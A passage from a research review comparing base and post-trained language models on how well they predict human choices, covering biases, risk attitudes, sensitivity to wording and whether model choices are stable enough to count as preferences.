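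Post-trained models were also less accurate than base models on a simpler test, which counts how often the model's top choice matches the person's. Overconfidence alone would not cause this difference, so post-training must have changed some of the models' top choices.

The accuracy test doesn't show how much of the original gap came from overconfidence. Researchers could measure this by fitting the best temperature for each model before scoring it. That would correct general overconfidence, so any remaining gap would have another cause.

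### What the model already knows about the person

The prompts in Psych-201 include the person's earlier answers, so even a model that hasn't learned how people in general feel about risk can predict that someone who has always taken the safe option will take it again.

Musslick (2025) distinguishes between predicting a participant's next response from their past ones and generating a whole sequence of choices unaided. A model can predict well and still behave implausibly when it generates choices on its own. The Psych-201 comparison tests only prediction, so it is easier than a test in which the model has no human answers to build on.

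The team also added descriptions of the participants to the prompts, written as interviews, with details such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis where available. These had a negligible effect on predictions (d between −0.02 and 0.02), even in studies of development, where age is known to matter. Personal details didn't help much in the life-story survey either, but in Psych-201 the transcript already shows how the person behaves, so a description has less to add.

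### Decisions with and without a history

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on decisions alone. In the main experiments, people divided a sum of money, decided whether to buy from a seller who might be lying, negotiated a price, or played one of two repeated games, one of which was the prisoner's dilemma. They played against language models but didn't know this for certain.

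The researchers correlated the probability each model gave to a decision with what people decided. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

| Human decisions | Pairs won by the base model | Pairs won by the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, all rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation, all rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Two repeated games, all rounds | 81 | 13 |
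| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models did better than post-trained models in 213 of the 235 comparisons that covered all rounds. They stayed well ahead when both models received identical plain prompts, and when the prompt asked for a prediction of what a human would do. But in the first round, before the players had any history, post-trained models did better more often. Their leads in persuasion and negotiation are small and could be due to chance. The leads in one-shot games and lotteries are much larger, but many of the pairs come from the same few model families, so they aren't independent evidence.

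Shapira and colleagues think that post-training teaches a model how people ought to behave. That helps the model match people's choices when people come close to the textbook solution, the Nash equilibrium. In the one-shot games, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with that equilibrium, compared with an average of 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models. In games with many rounds, however, people bluff and retaliate, which raters are unlikely to reward in an assistant.

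A standard result about learning from ratings shows how this could happen. Suppose developers train a model to maximise a reward r, with a penalty for drifting from its base version π₀. In the ideal case, the trained model's probabilities are

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Imagine that 60 percent of people accept a certain offer and that the base model gives "accept" a probability of 0.6. If accepting earns one more unit of reward than rejecting, and β is 0.5, the odds of accepting rise by a factor of e², from 1.5 to about 11. The probability of accepting becomes 0.92. The model still favours the more common decision, but it now nearly ignores the 40 percent of people who refuse.

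Another possible explanation is that base models are better at continuing a pattern. After the first round, the prompt includes the participant's own earlier decisions, and a base model may use them better whether or not people behave as they should. Hiding those decisions while leaving the opponent's moves visible would help separate the two explanations.

The tests without a history are the most relevant to what text alone teaches, because they come closest to having models predict which option people prefer without seeing examples. The post-trained models' lead in these tests suggests that later training adds something useful. But the number of wins doesn't show how far behind the base models were, and some may have lost because they failed to follow the task. The base models depended on prompts that ended partway through a rigidly formatted answer. With looser endings, the probability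 they assigned to the decision words fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent. Lotteries are also a limited test of what text teaches, since researchers can predict such choices using a network trained only on equations.

Post-training hurts predictions of risky choices in Psych-201 but helps with lotteries here, and the Psych-201 data could help explain why. The first response in each session has no earlier answers before it, so scoring only those responses would show whether the base models' advantage depends on the history. The two studies also use different measures, and correlation penalises overconfidence less severely than negative log-likelihood does.

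### Training on human choices

Further training on records of human behavior can also make a model more human-like. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201, which has 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. They left the original network unchanged and trained only added parameters, equal to 0.15 percent of its size. They trained the model to predict only the human responses, not the instructions around them.

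For participants left out of its training data, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 64 and 56 percent for the person's actual response. Specialised psychological models averaged 0.56, so Llama came close to them without training on the experiments, although its input included each participant's earlier answers.

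The later Psych-201 study tested Centaur on tasks that were not in its training data. Centaur's predictions improved on Llama's by a d of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. This gain is twice the average loss from training in reasoning, so post-training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. However, we can't use Centaur to determine what models learn from text alone, because its training data include many records of which option people chose.

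It is also unclear how much Centaur relies on people's earlier choices. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage over specialised models came from patterns in those choices. Centaur beat these models even when the prompt contained no psychological task, but on other tasks it did worse than them without the choice history.

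Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this explanation on fourteen smaller models they trained in a similar way. They replaced the descriptions of the options and outcomes with generic placeholders but kept the earlier choices. This destroyed 75.7 percent of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance. The models must therefore have been using the content of the task as well as the earlier choices. All fourteen models were trained on human choices, so we can't infer from this result how ordinary base models use a transcript.

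Centaur has also passed some tests without human answers to follow. In at least two of the three experiments Binz and colleagues ran with it, it had only its own earlier answers to go on. In a task with two slot machines, it earned about as much as people did and explored the less familiar machine about as much. Similar simulations with base and post-trained models would show whether the base models' advantage in Psych-201 remains when they have no human answers to follow.

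The smaller models also give some idea of what pretraining contributes. On familiar experiments, Oh and Gobet matched Centaur with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. On eighteen new experiments, the larger models did clearly better, and only three of the fourteen models beat the 14-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3, which had no training on human choices. Training on human choices seems to let even a small model predict behaviour in familiar experiments, but predicting behaviour in new ones seems to depend more on what the model learned in pretraining.

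### Biases that appear after instruction tuning

Some older results seem to contradict Psych-201. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that instruction tuning usually strengthened three biases known from human psychology.

One of these is the certainty effect. Many people choose a 20 percent chance of $4,000 over a 25 percent chance of $3,000, but choose a certain $3,000 over an 80 percent chance of $4,000, even though the second choice is the first with every probability multiplied by four.

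The decoy effect is a shift towards an option after someone adds a third option that is plainly worse than it. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by its logic. To calculate a bias score, the researchers took the share of answers that picked a target option when the bias should appear and subtracted the share that picked it in a neutral version. A positive score means the model shifted in the same direction as people do.

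| Bias | GPT-3: original → DaVinci-003 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Decoy effect, cheaper target | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Decoy effect, more expensive target | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

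The increases are clearest for the certainty effect and belief bias. But the base models' low scores don't prove that they hadn't learned these biases. In the decoy tests, the original GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. A model that ignores the options can score near zero and look perfectly rational. The researchers also scored base models from the probabilities of the possible answers, but tuned models from the answers they wrote.

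One follow-up test suggests that Mistral's certainty effect existed before instruction tuning. When the researchers showed the base model a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, its score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, close to the 0.29 that the instruction-tuned version scored without examples. The examples may have helped the base model recognise that it had to choose. But they made little difference to the other base models' scores, so this explanation may not apply to every model or bias.

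### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) looked for the source of these biases with a method they call cross-tuning. They trained each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Flan and Tulu-2, so that each model also received the data normally used for the other. Flan consists of language tasks in a question-and-answer format, while Tulu-2 consists mostly of conversations between users and assistants.

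They repeated each combination with three random seeds, because chance differences in training can also change a bias. They then measured 32 biases in each model and compared the lists of scores. The lists should be similar for models trained on the same instructions if instruction data determine the biases, and for models that start from the same pretrained model if pretraining does.

Models that shared a base resembled one another more than models that shared instruction data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data, and 0.014 on average for random groups. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained showed the same pattern.

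The separation is still modest, with an average distance of 1.18 between the lists of two models that shared a base and 1.33 between the lists of two that didn't. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as training text, so the experiment traces the biases to the base model but doesn't show that the text caused them.

A bias that comes from pretraining isn't necessarily human-like. After their usual instruction tuning, T5 had a certainty score of 0.17 and OLMo had one of −0.13, the opposite of the human effect. Most of the cross-tuned models kept the direction of their base model's bias, so the two base models passed on opposite biases even though both had learned from large amounts of text.

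The cross-tuning result is compatible with the earlier finding that instruction tuning strengthens biases. Every model in that comparison had received some instruction tuning, so although the experiment shows which kind of training determines the pattern, it doesn't show whether the pattern would be as strong without tuning. The base model may largely determine the direction of a bias, and instruction tuning may make it visible or stronger.

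### Why the studies disagree

*Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) compared three versions of GPT-3 with people on tasks involving grammar and knowledge of everyday events. The version trained on human feedback gave the most human-like answers and made more human-like mistakes. Its uncertainty also closely tracked how much people differed from one another. In Psych-201, by contrast, language tasks were among those where post-training did the most harm.

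The age of the models may explain part of this. Early base models often failed to treat a prompt as a question, so feedback could make them more human-like just by teaching them to answer. Newer base models are better at following an experiment's transcript, so post-training has less to correct and can instead make their choices less human-like. The Qwen results fit this explanation, since the gap was close to zero in Qwen2 and grew in later versions. Binz and colleagues also cite earlier work in which more rational answers replaced human-like biases as post-training became more extensive.

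The studies also define "human-like" differently. Suppose people are evenly split in the neutral version of a test, and 70 percent choose the safe option when it becomes certain. A base model stays at 50 percent in both versions, while the same model after post-training moves from 50 to 99 percent. The bias scores are 0.20 for people, 0 for the base model and 0.49 for the post-trained model, so only the post-trained model shows the human bias by that measure. But when the safe option is certain, the post-trained model's negative log-likelihood is 1.39, compared with 0.69 for the base model. Lower is better, so the base model would look more human-like in Psych-201.

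### Are recent base models trained only on human text?

These comparisons can separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, but they can't show whether the effects of pretraining come from human text or machine-written text. Alibaba's developers have said that earlier Qwen models generated trillions of tokens of pretraining text for Qwen3, including textbooks, questions with answers, and instructions. If a post-trained model writes such text, it can pass on what it learned from human ratings to a base model that was never trained on ratings.

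The experiment by Tice and colleagues with synthetic documents about AI suggests that even a small amount of synthetic text could matter. Preferences are more likely to pass through the ordinary content of such text than through the hidden transfer seen with lists of numbers, which was weak between models with different starting weights. For example, a synthetic textbook that recommends insulating a house and saving for retirement shows a base model what a cautious assistant would choose.

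Machine-written text of this kind should make base models more like post-trained ones. The gap between them widened in Qwen anyway, so machine-written text hasn't removed the difference between the two stages. Such text is a bigger problem for the claim that human text alone teaches a preference, because a recent base model could have acquired the preference indirectly from human raters.

It also makes the improvement in newer base models harder to interpret. These models may have learned more from human writing, but their training data may also have included synthetic questions and answers, or the experiments themselves. Binz and colleagues looked for signs that Llama 3.1 had memorised the prompts in Psych-101 and found none. That check doesn't cover later models, whose training data could include the published part of Psych-101.

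Researchers could test this with an open model family such as Olmo. They could remove the synthetic and instruction-style documents from its training text, train a new base model on the rest, and compare its predictions of people's first choices in gambles and games with those of the original base model. Testing the earliest language models would cost much less, and developers trained them before chatbot text was common online. But the original GPT-3, one of those models, tends to choose the last option, so such a test might reveal little.

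## Are the choices stable enough to count as preferences?

Models' choices are mostly stable when one option is clearly better, but often unstable when the options are close. Post-trained models nearly always choose an option that is better than the alternative in every respect, and they rarely prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In closer cases, reordering the options, rewording the question or adding an option that nobody would want can change their choice.

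This evidence bears mainly on the claim that a model has preferences of its own. On the behaviourist view, having a preference means choosing regularly, so tests of regularity come close to settling that claim. On the mentalist view, regular choice is only a precondition for having a preference. These tests provide much less evidence about whether a model predicts people's choices or chooses as people do. A model that always chose the most expensive flat would be perfectly stable but would predict hardly anyone's choices.

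### What stability requires

Suppose someone is looking at a near flat for 1,000 euros a month, a middle flat for 900 and a far flat for 800. The table gives an example of each condition and economists' name for it, if they have one.

| Condition | If the chooser does this | it should also do this |
|---|---|---|
| Order and tags don't matter | Picks the near flat from "A: near, B: far" | Picks the near flat from "A: far, B: near" |
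| Equivalent wording doesn't matter | Picks the near flat when asked to "choose" | Picks the near flat when asked to "select" |
| Equal treatment of identical options (reflexivity) | Sees "A: near, B: near" | Picks A and B equally often |
| Better in every respect wins (monotonicity) | Sees two flats, one both cheaper and nearer | Picks that one |
| No cycles (transitivity) | Picks near over middle, and middle over far | Picks near over far |
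| No sudden jumps (continuity) | Picks the near flat at 1,000 euros but not at 1,500 | Is indifferent at some rent in between |
| Irrelevant options don't matter (independence of irrelevant alternatives) | Picks near twice as often as far | Still does so after someone adds a flat that is dearer and further away than both |

Cycles undermine the idea of a preference the most. Someone who preferred the near flat to the middle one, the middle one to the far one, and the far one to the near one would pay a little for each swap and end up in the original flat with less money. The last condition concerns the odds of choosing one option over another, not just which is chosen more often, so a chooser can keep the same favourite throughout and still fail it.

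### Twelve models and 170 portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested all of these conditions except equivalent wording, which they treated as a separate check. They used a grid of 170 investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. All twelve models had been post-trained. A score of 1 is perfect, and the last column gives estimated risk aversion.

| Model | No cycles | Identical options | Irrelevant option | Risk aversion (β) |
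|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
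| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

Every model also scored 1.000 for choosing a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and 1.000 for continuity.

The cycle scores count only sets of three portfolios in which the first two choices imply an answer to the third. A model that answered the third question at random would score 0.5, so even Haiku's 0.857 is well above chance. Some of Haiku's cycles may be sampling errors, because the researchers estimated its preferences from 25 answers per question, which can reverse the order of two portfolios it rates almost equally. On the other hand, a third of the pairs had a plainly better portfolio, which makes cycles less likely. The scores also include the position correction, which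 averages over both orders of the options. If someone asks each question only once, a model that always takes the first option will choose A over B, B over C and C over A when the questions list them that way.

The next two columns look alarming, but they are hard to compare between models. Both use the formula

score = 2 / (1 + F)

When the options are identical, F is the odds that the model picks its favoured tag. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.836 means a split of about 58 to 42 between the tags, and Qwen 3 8B's 0.014 means it picks the same tag more than 99 percent of the time. When an irrelevant portfolio is added, F is the factor by which it changes the odds between the other two. This factor is about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 15 for Gemma 4.

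A decisive model does badly on this formula because all its odds are large. One more percentage point of expected return is estimated to add 1.48 to a portfolio's logit in Gemma 4 but only 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B. Converted to return using these estimates, the average position bonus in the main set of questions was worth about 0.4 percentage points for Gemma 4 and about 4.5 for Llama. A similar rough calculation puts the effect of the irrelevant portfolio at 1.8 points for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama. So Gemma 4, which had the worst scores, gave position and the irrelevant portfolio less weight relative to return than Llama, which had the best. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a higher risk, position decided 4 percent of Gemma 4's choices and 14 percent of Llama's. Raising the temperature would improve both scores for every model without changing how it ranks the portfolios.

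The irrelevant option changes the model's choices more when the other two options are closely matched. If the odds fall from 1,000 to 1 to 65 to 1, the model still picks the same portfolio more than 98 percent of the time. If the odds started even, the same 15-fold change would raise one portfolio's share of the choices from 50 percent to 94 percent.

Buchanan and Foster say that the two kinds of failure are strongly correlated, but in their results the correlation across the twelve models is only about 0.24, which could easily be chance.

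### Is a bias between identical options harmless?

Buchanan and Foster argue that favouring one of two identical portfolios has no economic consequence, because the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way. This is right for a single investor. The condition is also open to question, since a person who always takes the nearer of two identical tins from a shelf isn't being irrational.

The bias matters if the options differ in a way the description leaves out. Suppose two companies sell the same fund at the same price, and thousands of investors ask the same model which to buy. No investor loses anything, but the company at the top of the list gets nearly all the business. Companies would then have a reason to compete for the top position instead of offering better funds. Mohammadi cites research in which shopping agents built on language models chose different products depending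 on where the products appeared on the page.

Buchanan and Foster's own comparison of mirrored questions shows that position also decided many choices between different portfolios, especially those of about equal value, although they say that models choose by position only when the portfolios are identical. An investor most needs the model to have a preference when portfolios are about equal in value, because the arithmetic doesn't settle the choice.

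### How much risk will a model accept?

To estimate risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values a portfolio at

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β is the penalty for risk. All twelve estimates of β were positive, so every model was risk-averse. Take a portfolio with a return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10, and another with a return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 35. The riskier one has the higher value if β is below about 0.0056. By the fitted formula, eight of the models would choose it, while GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral would choose the safer one.

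These estimates are precise for one wording of the question but can change a lot with another. With the same portfolios laid out as a compact table, Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, close to indifference to risk, and Ministral's fell from 0.0114, the highest of all, to 0.0043. With a third wording, which used "select" instead of "choose", Llama's was 0.0058 and Ministral's was again 0.0043. The estimates for the other five open models changed less, and every model's estimate stayed above zero. The finding that a model is risk-averse therefore holds when the wording changes, but a ranking of models by caution may not.

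Buchanan and Foster also trained a chosen risk attitude into Llama 3.1 8B. They picked a value of β, calculated from the formula how large the logit gap should be for each pair of portfolios, and adjusted the model's weights to bring its gaps closer to those targets. They added penalties for favouring a position, creating cycles and responding to irrelevant options. On new portfolios, the model with a target of 0.0001 had an estimated β of 0.000087, and the model with a target of 0.0045 had one of 0.004560. (The paper says that both targets fall within the 95 percent confidence intervals. Its own standard errors put both just outside, though the misses are too small to matter.)

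The training took less than an hour for one model and two and a half hours for the other, and raised the score for identical options to about 0.99 in both. The score for irrelevant options rose from 0.920 to 0.948 in the nearly risk-neutral model but fell to 0.800 in the more cautious one. With an earlier version of the training that lacked the extra penalties, the nearly risk-neutral model scored only 0.606 and 0.355 on these two measures, respectively.

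In this experiment, a few hours of training on an economist's formula produced choices that were in some respects more consistent than the original model's. If we found such a model without knowing its history, we couldn't tell from its consistency whether it had learned its attitude to risk from human writing, from raters or from a formula.

### The same attitude in three different tasks

A person who is careful with money may be reckless on a bicycle. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models show the same attitude to risk across different tasks. Six commercial models and 100 people steered a drone through an unseen wind, decided how urgently a patient needed care, and divided money between safer and riskier assets.

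The researchers wanted to separate how dangerous a situation seems from how boldly someone acts in it. They asked each participant to rate the danger from 0 to 100, sorted the decisions into five grades from cautious to bold, and fitted a curve that gives the expected decision at each level of danger. They defined the participant's risk attitude as the curve's average height.

Most models were consistent within a task. For a given level of perceived danger, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision 99.7 percent of the time on average, and Grok 4, the least consistent, did so 80.3 percent of the time. The danger ratings were sometimes less consistent. Qwen3-Max's ratings of the same drone flight had a standard deviation of about half their average.

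Five of the six models kept exactly the same order from most cautious to boldest across the three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The agreement among the other five is too close to be explained by leaving out Grok 4 after seeing the results. If the rankings were random, the chance that removing one of the six models would leave three identical rankings is less than one in 2,000.

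It is less certain what the rankings measure. A model that habitually gives high danger ratings will look bold, because it will seem to accept more danger when it takes the same action as other models. That habit could carry over from task to task and produce a stable ranking even if the model has no stable attitude to risk. In the drone task, participants also rated the danger after the flight was over, so the rating can't have guided their decisions. Comparing the models' actions in identical situations would avoid both problems.

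Sun and colleagues also found that the models' attitudes fell within a narrow part of the human range. They attribute this to post-training, but they tested no base models, and a sample of six models will usually span a narrower range than a sample of 100 people.

### How much of a choice depends on the wording?

Mohammadi's audit of prompt words attributed only a small part of one model's answer to the prices and travel times of two flights. The audit also compares a $150 rise in the price of one flight with ten edits that don't change the flights themselves, such as writing "Option" for "Flight" or replacing a comma with a semicolon. This test is more realistic because a researcher could have written every version of the question, unlike the half-empty prompts of the word-by-word method.

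In Qwen 3.8 27B and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together got more credit than the price rise in half of the sixteen flight questions. In the two Gemma models, the price rise got more credit than all ten edits in three quarters of the questions. The edits also changed how much the price mattered. For Muse Glimmer, raising a flight's price lowered the log-odds of choosing it by 3.25 in the original wording and by 2.50 after all ten edits. Edits unrelated to time or money could therefore change a researcher's estimate of what an hour of travel time is worth in dollars.

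The share of credit given to prices and travel times is harder to interpret. Across four models and three products, the median share ranged from below 10 percent to about 40 percent. But for Muse Glimmer, the four values were four of 49 pieces, so an equal division would have given them only 8 percent. For Qwen, the share rose from 19 to 65 percent when Mohammadi treated everything other than the four values as a single piece. A low share also doesn't mean that a model ignores the product. In the ten flight questions where one flight was plainly better, every model chose that flight with a probability above 0.9.

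Answers to moral questions can be even more sensitive to wording. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) varied the wording of the trolley problem, which asks about sacrificing one person to save several, and found that this shifted responses by 69 to 100 percentage points. Some of these shifts may not be instability. One version replaced "Should I pull the lever?" with "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", and a thoughtful person could answer those differently. The paper also suggests that asking a model for advice may lead it to refuse, and it concludes that no version is a better guide than the others to what the model really favours.

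Other results suggest that the choices are stable. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that models' decisions in value-guided tasks changed very little across five wordings of the prompt. When ten models answered a values questionnaire in English and Chinese, each model's two sets of scores correlated at 0.954 or higher. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), by contrast, translating 18 dilemmas into English changed the probability of a given choice by about 0.20 on average and flipped between two and six of each model's answers.

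Both findings can be true, because a questionnaire score averages over several answers. A model may rank kindness above wealth in both languages and still change its answer to a particular dilemma in which the two are nearly balanced. Broad priorities therefore seem to be more stable than single decisions, so a model's average score isn't a reliable guide to what it would do in one case.

### Fitting a utility function

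*Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for such priorities across a wide range of scenarios. It asked whether a model's many separate choices between outcomes fit a single scale of value. The method uses a random utility model with bell-shaped noise, in which

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average value of an outcome, σ is how much that value fluctuates, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The paper reports that the choices fitted such a scale surprisingly well, and fitted it better as models became more capable. It concludes that value systems emerge in language models.

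Critics replied that in several cases the order of the answers influenced the model more strongly than the outcomes did. The paper had averaged over both orders, and a defender argued that order is one more source of the noise that the formula already includes. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but it means that the fitted scale describes a tendency across many versions of a question and may not tell us what the model will do with any one of them. For example, a model that always picks the first answer will choose each outcome half the time across both orders, so it will look the same as a model that is indifferent.

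Another objection was that short questions reveal only the model's default character. The same model might choose differently in another role, or after a long discussion of the subject with a thoughtful user. Varying the order of the answers doesn't test this.

A good fit also can't show whether a model has values of its own or only repeats other people's. Most people would rather lose an umbrella than a wallet, and a wallet than a leg. A model that only repeated these opinions would also rank the three losses in a consistent order, and a more capable model would repeat them more accurately. We would therefore expect coherence to grow with capability in either case.

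One way to test whether stable choices reflect preferences is to see whether the fitted utilities affect anything else the model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tied success at a task to a consequence that the model ranked high or low, and had judges compare the resulting work without knowing which consequence was at stake. It reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. A person who cares about an outcome will usually try harder to bring it about, so this counts against treating the utilities as motives. It is weaker evidence against preferences in general, since a model may already be doing its best, or may not believe the promised consequence will happen.

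A small experiment posted online tested whether models' preferences add up, so that a model that likes writing a poem and likes inventing a sea creature also likes doing both. It gave GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 choices between twelve tasks, and then between sequences of two tasks. The rating of a sequence generally rose with the sum of the ratings of its parts. The exception was "Do nothing", which Haiku rated below many single tasks but above sequences made of those same tasks. The models never had to carry out any of the tasks, so this is unlikely to reflect tiredness, as it might in a person.

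The ratings had the same sign in both models, whether the models answered in free text or in a fixed format. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because five of the twelve tasks were seriously harmful, such as designing a lethal virus, and developers train assistants to refuse those. But the strength of the ratings often differed between the two formats by more than chance would explain.

### Would people pass these tests?

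People would fail some of these tests. The Americans in the life-story survey chose the same life only about three quarters of the time when they saw a pair again, and they slightly favoured the story that came first. People also violate independence from irrelevant alternatives through the decoy effect, in which a plainly worse third option shifts their choices. Buchanan and Foster note that people's attitudes to risk also vary from one area of life to another. We don't usually conclude from this that people have no preferences, so we shouldn't conclude it about a model merely because it fails the same tests.

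Little is known about whether models fail these tests by more than people do. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that people's moral judgements also shift with order and wording, and describes the comparison with models as unsettled. Buchanan and Foster tested no people. Their scores would be difficult to match in a human experiment anyway, because they rely on the odds of choosing one of two identical portfolios over the other, and a single answer from a person doesn't reveal those odds.

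Models appear more consistent than people when researchers repeat a question, but the test is easier for models. The survey's respondents had four weeks of other experiences between their two answers, while the model received exactly the same text both times. A closer equivalent would reword the second question or put unrelated conversation before it.

Some of the models' failures have no obvious human counterpart. Mohammadi cites research in which models reacted to changes in survey questions that did not affect people's answers, and no human reader could respond to an invisible character. These effects can also reach strong preferences. A few blank lines weakened Gemma 4 12B's strong preference for the cheaper flight, and it is hard to imagine them doing the same to a human traveller's.
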